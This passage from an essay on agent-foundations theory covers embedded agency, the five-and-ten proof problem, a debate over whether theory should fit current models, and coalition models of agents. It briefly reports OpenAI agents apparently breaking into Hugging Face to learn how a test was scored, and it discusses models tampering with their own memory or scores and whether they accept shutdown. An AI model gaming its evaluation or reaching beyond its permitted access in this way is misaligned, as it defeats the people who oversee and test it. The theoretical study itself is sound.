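Experiments have not established whether current models have gaps of this kind. One test would be to find a model that sometimes picks a shorter run and sometimes a longer one, slightly improve one of the two runs, and check whether the model now always picks the improved run.

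### Agents inside the world they reason about

The power-seeking theorems assume that the agent is separate from its environment. The robot at the fork sees everything relevant, has a fixed list of actions, and can't be altered by anything it meets. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant study agents without this separation. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, but an AI system in the real world is part of the world it has to model. It is smaller than that world, consists of parts that could work against one another, and can change itself or build a successor.

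One of their examples shows how this can lead an agent to get even a simple choice wrong. An agent that knows its own program must take either $5 or $10, and it decides by looking for proofs about what would follow from each action. Suppose it proves that taking the $5 gets it $5 and that taking the $10 gets it nothing, so it takes the $5. The second statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem can allow the agent to find that proof before it acts, and the agent never discovers the mistake because it never takes the $10. Under expected utility theory, the agent should compare the consequences of the two actions, but the theory doesn't include a way to work out the consequences of an action the agent can prove it won't take.

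Language models don't choose by searching for proofs about themselves, so this example applies to a kind of agent that doesn't yet exist. Other parts of *Embedded Agency* assume much less about the system. The charity forecaster's announcements affect the donations it is forecasting. The shop's ordering system reads notes it wrote earlier. OpenAI's agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test was scored. Each system can affect its own inputs, memory or score, and this can cause trouble even if the system doesn't closely fit a utility function.

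Embedded agency therefore depends less than Thornley's theorem on how well AI systems fit the ideal. This generality also means that it mostly identifies problems and seldom predicts what a system will do. It also shows a limit of the fork example, because a robot that could rewrite its own record of utilities would have an option that the count leaves out.

### Whether the theory should fit today's models

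Researchers disagree about how much agent foundations should rely on evidence from existing systems. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that experiments on current models are no use to his own work because the models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks building them just to study them would be far too dangerous. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

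An anonymous commenter on Altair's post replied that a theory that explains nothing about humans or current models may explain nothing about the first powerful AI systems either. The commenter quoted Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be a mess with no clearly separated goal. Computation may also have been unusually easy to describe mathematically. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that agents might be more like the complex systems that researchers have to observe and simulate.

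Altair answered that he constantly checks his assumptions against reality but does not yet have a theory that makes claims strong enough to test. He wants one that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, so he and his critics disagree mostly about when testing should begin. His claim that current models don't display the phenomenon is itself empirical, and its truth may depend on whether he means pursuing long assigned tasks, which models already commonly do, or having goals that persist without instructions.

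The commenter proposes instead that a theory of agency should also fit the minds that researchers can already examine. Such a theory need not treat language models as small versions of future systems. It might explain, for example, why a model can achieve assigned goals that it doesn't seem to hold otherwise. In the same discussion, Cole Wyeth said that theory had led him to expect language models to approximate Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor, when they learn from examples in a prompt. He reported that they apparently do this reasonably well, but he called the evidence very loose.

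The main risk of this approach is that a theory could fit today's models too closely and fail when training methods change, as the view of language models as pure predictors partly did. The commenter aysja pointed out that many basic scientific concepts, including Turing machines and parts of relativity, came from thought before experiment. Even so, a theory should still state where it applies. Turner and Tadepalli's result does this fairly well. It applies to systems that can be redirected by changing their goals, and researchers could look for that property in models of any strength.

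Other researchers would replace the ideal agent. Demski's partial agents ignore some of the ways they could improve their score. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Richard Ngo looks for one theory of agents at every scale, from the parts of a mind to whole organisations. He treats larger agents as coalitions of smaller ones, but objects to merging the members into one expected utility maximiser because they would have a reason to misreport what they want. If a family chose its holidays by adding up everyone's stated utilities, whoever exaggerated most would get their way. Ngo therefore wants coalitions to use procedures that reward honesty.

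Ngo does think simple general laws are worth pursuing. In a comment on Altair's post, he wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically over several years and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Like shard theory, theories of this kind can explain too much. A coalition with enough members can produce almost any behaviour. A theory of partial agents has a similar problem if researchers decide which routes an agent ignores only after watching it. Both become testable when researchers name the coalition's members or the ignored routes in advance. Shah worries that capable systems would learn to use the routes they had ignored. This also needs testing over several generations of models, because a theory of partial agents would be of little use if they soon became full agents.

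The table lists some findings that would help decide between these approaches.

| Possible finding | What it would change in the theory |
|---|---|
| In newer models, preferred outcomes start to affect work on unrelated tasks | Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training instils a goal becomes more plausible |
| Models accept shutdown in unfamiliar situations, whatever their task | Random goals are a poor starting point, and theorists need to model how training produces stable habits |
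| Models remain undecided between short and long runs after a small improvement to one | Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to them, and his proposal looks more practical |
| Such gaps disappear with further training | Complete preferences become a better assumption for later systems |
| Models trained on long tasks increasingly tamper with their own memory or scores | Embedded agency becomes more urgent, and models with a fixed line around the agent become less useful |
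| Replacing one part of a system changes some of its aims and leaves the rest intact | Theories of composite agents gain support over theories with a single utility function |
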